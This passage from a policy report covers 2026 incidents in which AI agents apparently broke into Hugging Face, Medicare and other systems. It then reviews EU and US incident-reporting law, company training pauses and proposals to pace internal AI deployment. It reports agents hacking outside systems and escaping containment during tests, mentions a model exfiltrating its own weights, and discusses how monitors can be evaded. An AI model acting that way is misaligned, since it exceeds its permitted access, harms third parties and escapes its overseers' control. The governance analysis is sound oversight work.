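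Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Officials were checking whether the agent had affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

The time it takes to search billions of runs can explain some of the companies' delay, but not the 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident. Reuters also found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they said anything. A government body itself reported only one of these cases, the British test, which it was running.

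### What Europe requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act is the law most likely to have required reports. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives a company five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

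LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from a legal research institute, argues that the duty could easily have missed even the Hugging Face case. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
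- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems built for a particular purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition to them. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough breach of rights. That leaves harm to property, which in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects. The definition, read literally, would not cover a break-in by hundreds of AI agents if it damaged nothing physical.

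The Commission has tried to fix this. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the Code has similar wording. Neither text binds a court, but the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules. The wording could also be read to cover a model's attacks on others, or only attacks on the model. LawAI favours the broader reading, partly because the Commission's examples include a model that causes a breach itself by copying its own weights out of a secure environment.

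The second obstacle is that Article 55 applies only to models a company has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model behind the attack. LawAI thinks this model could not have triggered the reporting duty on its own. But Sol was also involved, which brought the incident under the Act, and a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, the harm could have been the same, but OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it.

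Some lawyers think the duty is wider, and that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement begins only at launch. The argument from Recital 97, that internal use can itself bring a model under the Act, could widen the duty further.

LawAI suspects that this uncertainty partly explains why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI was still investigating in September whether its agents were responsible. A clearer definition would not have led the company to report an event it had failed to notice. The Medicare case is a better test of LawAI's explanation, because OpenAI had a record of it in August.

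LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that companies must report attacks by a model, and to clarify when they must report a near miss. It would also extend the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it is unsure whether the present law allows this. Another option is to protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as regulators do in aviation. That would reduce the incentive to keep quiet, but it could let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting promptly.

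### American law after the incidents

SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of these cases, since nobody was hurt. LawAI adds that public information does not show whether OpenAI's internal model was above the law's computing threshold, so the law might not have covered it at all. When a report is due, it needs only a "short and plain" description of the incident, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation.

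California has started to respond with Executive Order N-9-26, which directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report an autonomous cyberattack, or a model's escape from their controls, even if no harm follows. Its proposal would cover all their models, including those still in training, and let the state compel records and testimony.

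In Congress, Suhas Subramanyam had sought containment rules within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI considers it plausible that the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, could also apply, but a court would have to decide whether a company can intend a break-in that its agent committed without being asked. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the question and Congress to extend the law to companies that recklessly let their agents hack others.

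### The companies slow some training

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety concerns. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, were still on hold. Smaller runs and product work continued.

Hugging Face was only part of the reason. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, which committed the company to pause development at that level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

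The new safeguards increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. Automatic monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after a monitor detects a problem, and longer if the monitors miss it.

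Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also suspended outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them or improve monitoring.

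Both companies reported these slowdowns themselves, and OpenAI did not reply when asked when its two weeks had begun, according to Seetharaman at Reuters. Both were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026), so they had a commercial reason to look responsible. But the extra computing and the reassigned engineers were a real burden on internal work, which the June restrictions had barely affected.

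The pauses probably slowed progress only slightly. If OpenAI was improving as fast as Anthropic and had stopped all its research for two weeks, it would have lost about 1.1 points of progress on Anthropic's capability index (28.8 points per year × 14/365). That is less than a quarter of the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, so its loss was presumably smaller, at least up to the end of the two weeks.

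Both companies also accepted outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, and METR agreed to review Anthropic's cases. No government had to order these reviews, but the companies could choose the reviewers and agree on the terms.

### Governments start asking about containment

The Medicare breach led Australia to set up a taskforce and order a rapid review by government agencies. It also gave the government another reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

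The European Commission had begun sending formal questions to AI developers in August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the developers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the questions covered security, including whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape. Days later, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

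Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

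Governments can therefore pay attention to internal risks before a release. Damage to someone outside the company seems to have prompted them to do so. Washington's stated reasons for acting in June did not include Mythos's earlier misbehaviour inside Anthropic, but the summer's incidents had victims who could complain, including a government. The response may also have been stronger because the later incidents were more serious and because the Commission could not enforce its rules on these models until August.

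The companies may still have a good defence in Europe. Lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market applies, because the agents escaped during tests. There is also a practical case for such an exemption, because a company has to switch off some safeguards to learn how dangerous a model could be, and it might test less if every accident could bring a large fine.

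But the Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attack, so LawAI does not think an incident escapes the reporting duty just because it happened during a test. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The defence looks weaker for Sol than for the internal model. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, before its agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so if that release included Europe, Sol was already on the market there. If the exemption protects models that have never been on the market, the Commission may be able to punish OpenAI for Sol's part in the break-in but not for that of the internal model, which did most of the damage.

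## July to December 2026: proposals to regulate models before release

At the end of July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not calling for a slowdown now.

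Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A count on 28 July found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. These were roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff listed on LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately.

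The signatories did not specify what the tools should be. Others had several candidates, some of them older than the letter.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who checks | Main cost | Pathway to harm it addresses best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal use | Using a model for sensitive work such as AI research | Regulators and trusted outsiders; the public sees summaries | Staff time and some risk to secrets | All five, but only by informing people |
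| Regulating the company | Yearly spending on AI research or computing | Depends on the duties attached | Depends on the duties attached | Potentially all five, including theft |
| Embedded evaluators | So far, the company's consent | Outside experts working inside the company | Giving outsiders access to secrets | Misaligned models; research beyond oversight |
| Wait before internal use | A new model much more capable than the last | An auditor | Ten to 90 days without the model | Misaligned models |
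| Nine-month rule | Using a model for AI research | Auditors who can see what models are doing | Slower research | Research beyond oversight |
| Release before research | Using a model for AI research | Auditors, though anyone can check the release date | Slower research or a hasty release | Outsized power |

### What companies would disclose

State laws already require summaries of internal risk, but a company can comply while saying very little. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of specific questions for companies to answer about any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems. They include models that customers can also use, because a public model may have far more access to sensitive systems inside the company. The questions fall into four groups:

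- **Capabilities.** How does the model score on public tests of AI research and software engineering? How does it differ from the models on sale, and how much of the company's internal AI use runs on it?
- **Use.** Does it work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safeguards.** What monitors the model, and have staff tried to get it to fool the monitors?
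- **Governance.** Who has access, which uses does the company forbid, and what will it do if the model behaves alarmingly?

Some of the answers are sensitive. If a rival learned that a company had suddenly shifted computing towards internal research, it might speed up its own research, and a misaligned model could use a published description of its monitors to evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. A company could report its computing as relative shares instead of exact amounts. It could tell auditors immediately that a new internal model belonged to the same family as a public one, and tell everyone else after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues admit that none of these measures removes the risk of embarrassment, since a regulator may dislike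 what it reads.

The extra work looks modest, because companies already run many of the tests for their product launches. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the scores after each major change to an internal model or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Updating after major changes is important because, at the pace Anthropic's models were improving in 2026, a report that came only every 90 days could describe a model 7 points behind the current one on the company's capability index, more than the average gap between its internal and public models.

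Disclosure alone does not stop anything, but the other proposals require much of the same information. For example, an auditor cannot enforce a limit on AI research by models without knowing which models do it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In July 2025, a year before the letter, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large AI developers as organisations. The laws would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing, or a similar measure, passed a threshold. The United States already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change too quickly for separate rules on each.

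They mainly criticized the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which SB 53 later adopted. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, matched or beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took far fewer operations than that to train. The o1 models also did better when they had more time to think about a question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. Developers could disagree about whether to count a failed training run, or the computing that produced artificial training data.

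Automated research makes the problem worse. If a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, the company could use that design to train a better model with a tenth of the computing power. The better model may then fall below the threshold because the research succeeded, just when officials would most want to know about it.

A rule triggered by a company's spending would cover even companies with no revenue, which the state laws mostly exempt. It would also give the company continuing duties, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by insiders, which a rule that applies only at release could not do. Officials would then not need to worry about when a model is finished.

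The proposal's weakness is that its trigger determines only whom the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left open how strict the duties should be, so their proposal could support anything from light reporting to tight supervision. A spending threshold could also fail if automated research became cheap enough for a small company to reach the frontier, though in 2025 they counted only five to ten American firms building frontier systems.

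### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two organisations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has a defined scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

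People with this kind of access can find flaws that a written report would miss because the company doesn't know about them. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

The limits on publication could matter more than they appear to. After Anthropic redacted parts of the November report on its research speed, METR could tell the public its conclusions but not let anyone check the reasons for them. The evaluators also have no power to stop a training run, and a company can decline to renew its agreement with them.

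*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider control over the pace of progress. Amodei would also let the government block internal training and use, as well as releases, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Anthropic had previously supported a power to block unsafe releases. Extending it to internal use would give officials a power they lacked in June.

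### Three rules about timing

Anthropic held Mythos back for 24 hours before opening it to staff. In November, Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a legal minimum, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90:

1. During training, the company regularly saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. It sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short code computed from the exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the code, so the auditor can later confirm which version the company used without ever holding the model.
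3. For the length of the wait, the company may only test the checkpoint for safety. It may also keep training it.
4. After that, staff can use it.

The wait would apply to models that are above a minimum capability level and much more capable than the last model to complete the wait. The minimum is meant to exempt harmless models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. Wang decided against blocking further training during the wait because that would give companies a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

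Ten days of tests might have caught the misbehaviour that Anthropic's one-day check of Mythos missed, but the misbehaviour arose in real work, so the longer tests might have missed it too. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as faults that appear only when many agents work together, which is why she would raise the limit over time.

In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested letting companies use an AI model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Jacob Brinton's rule, mentioned earlier, would instead let companies use a model for their research only after releasing it to the public.

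Suppose a company finishes training a hypothetical model called Larch on 1 March 2027 and sends the model's hash to an auditor the same day. It plans to release Larch fifteen weeks later, on 14 June, which is about as long as Anthropic's staff had Mythos before the public did. If no rule applies, staff start using Larch on 2 March, after a day of checks.

| Rule | AI research with Larch starts | Other internal work starts | Research starts if Larch is never released | Research starts if the government delays release by 90 days |
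|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 March | 2 March | 2 March | 2 March |
| Wang, 10 days | 11 March | 11 March | 11 March | 11 March |
| Wang, 90 days | 30 May | 30 May | 30 May | 30 May |
| Nine months | 1 December | 2 March | 1 December | 1 December |
| Brinton | 14 June | 2 March | Never | 12 September |

Wang's ten-day wait delays the company by nine days. Of the three rules, it is the easiest to accept and slows research the least, but it covers every internal use, so an employee who used Larch to hack someone in early March would be breaking it. The nine-month rule and Brinton's rule would let that employee use Larch from 2 March for anything except AI research. None of the three protects against theft, because the weights exist from 1 March under all of them.

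Under the nine-month rule, customers would have Larch for 170 days before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and counts it as a benefit, because outsiders could study a model before it influenced the next one. At the 2026 pace, models gain about 21.6 points on Anthropic's index in nine months, more than four times the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. The rule would slow that pace, so the real difference would be smaller.

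Brinton's rule is the only one under which delaying a model's release would also delay research, which would meet Eli Lifland's main objection to such delays. A 90-day hold on Larch would keep it out of the company's research until 12 September, so the easiest measure for a government to take would also affect the activity that worries safety researchers most.

The same feature would give the company a strong reason to cut its safety tests short, because releasing Larch on 2 March would let it start research with the model 104 days sooner. The company might also make a token release, perhaps at a price almost nobody would pay. A government could respond by defining a real release and requiring tests first, but Brinton's simple rule would then depend on the kind of review that caused so much trouble in June. The rule also works badly for some dangers. It would push the developer of a model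 with dangerous knowledge of biology either to offer the model to everyone or not to use it for research at all.

### How much time a wait would buy

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. On 30 November, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

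Two groups quickly estimated how long a waiting period would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, predicted that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

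These delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. According to Gould and Bostock, this is because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while Larch waits. The total delay is still longer than a single wait, presumably because every new generation has to wait.

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model assumes a fast feedback loop in AI research. If progress depends more on experiments and computing power, as sceptics expect, a wait would slow it less, but there would also be less danger to avoid. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage of rules on AI research, because people who doubt there will be a fast loop should expect such rules to have little downside.

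Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Assuming that the company's other research continued, Lifland estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. But Anthropic delayed training mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. METR had argued in 2025 that security should be checked before training, and by that reasoning the six weeks may be more useful than a much longer wait afterwards.

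### Checking compliance

A hash can show which weights a company registered, but not whether anyone used them early or whether a model writing code was helping to build its successor. To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice. Auditors would also have to decide when training had finished. If a company adjusts a model every month, a strict rule would restart the nine months each time, while a loose one would let a greatly improved model keep its original date.

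Other proposals avoid some of these judgements by measuring how companies use their computing power. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results are published, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Publication would discourage cheating, because rivals could read any capability research that a company disguised as safety research.

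Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how auditors could check such limits in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user and the model involved. Auditors would examine the log and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a company spending 66% of its computing on capability research when its limit was 20%. It would be much less useful for a 5% limit, because an error of six percentage points would be larger than the limit. The same logs could help enforce a waiting period, because they would record which model each job used.

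OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain level until people could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but think other methods are better, because companies could game this one. Their example is a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably have a higher perplexity on ordinary text than other models of similar ability.

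All these measures are harder to misuse than the government's approach in June. A fixed wait or a limit on computing applies to every frontier company equally, so officials cannot easily use it to punish one they dislike. The AI Futures Project also considered a limit on risk itself, under which independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In theory this is the best targeted proposal, because it would reward a company for being safer as well as for being slower. In the project's worked example the limit was roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, while American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody can reliably measure such a risk for AI, and a hostile government could pressure the assessors. By December, Lifland's group had come to think this was the wrong method for now.

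### Rivals abroad

The usual objection to any domestic limit is that China would not follow it. The AI Futures Project answers that Chinese companies benefit from American progress by training on the answers of American models and perhaps by stealing algorithms or weights, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China matters more to the US than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the US could slow down for a while and still catch up quickly if it had to. Parrack considers whether China might pool its computing power while American companies remain divided. If four American companies split the US total equally, each would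 still have more than twice as much as China. The argument is weaker if export controls on chips fail, because the US advantage depends on them.

These replies support a delay of months better than one of years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential in his view. Amodei rejects a pause and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also wants talks with China on safety. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would be compatible with both views.

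### Safety work and official staff

Researchers who study how to control AI also use AI in their work, so a rule that takes away their best model could slow them down. One commentator on the employees' letter was "shocked" by how much agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew. But he concluded, contrary to the objectors, that if the tools are now that good, an extra six months with them could be very valuable.

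Wang's waiting period would allow safety testing from the first day but not other safety research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research and monitoring from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemption if companies abused it. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so it would be hard to decide what to exempt. The project would prefer most of the slowdown to come later, when models are more dangerous but also better at helping with safety. A nine-month rule partly achieves this, because its effect is small while AI contributes little to research and grows large once AI does most of it.

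Governments would also need people who can tell whether an audit is any good. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and to pass a transparency law on automated AI research. Two of its researchers, Tim Fist and Saif Khan, had examined the claims in the employees' letter. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, accepts that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research. It calls its recommendations "low-regret", meaning roughly that they would be worth adopting even if the case for slowing down proved weak. More expertise fits that description well, because it would improve a release review as much as an inspection of internal models.

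A shortage of staff is a better argument against complicated rules than against simple ones. Outside auditors could do most of the daily work, and a ten-day wait requires officials to do little more than choose the auditor and punish violations. Lifland accepts that officials with the power to block internal use would make many disputed decisions, but he still prefers that to letting each company judge the risks of its own work.

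### What governments have adopted

Disclosure has progressed furthest towards becoming law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted parts of it, but they don't require answers to most of the specific questions that Charnock and colleagues proposed. These states have also partly adopted regulation of the company, since their heaviest duties depend on a developer's size. However, they measure size by revenue and still use the training threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, though these would not place evaluators permanently inside a company.

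The federal government has preferred to seek promises from companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should set up: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The controls should operate during both training and deployment, and should stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Including training is a notable change from the June order, which began with a planned release.

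But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The employees' request for international work has had a small response. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help the two countries learn to share information, but it does not slow anything. Neither the three state laws nor the accord includes a waiting period, a nine-month rule or a requirement to release a model before using it for research. In early December 2026, the closest measure was Anthropic's 14-day experiment, which the company can end at any time.
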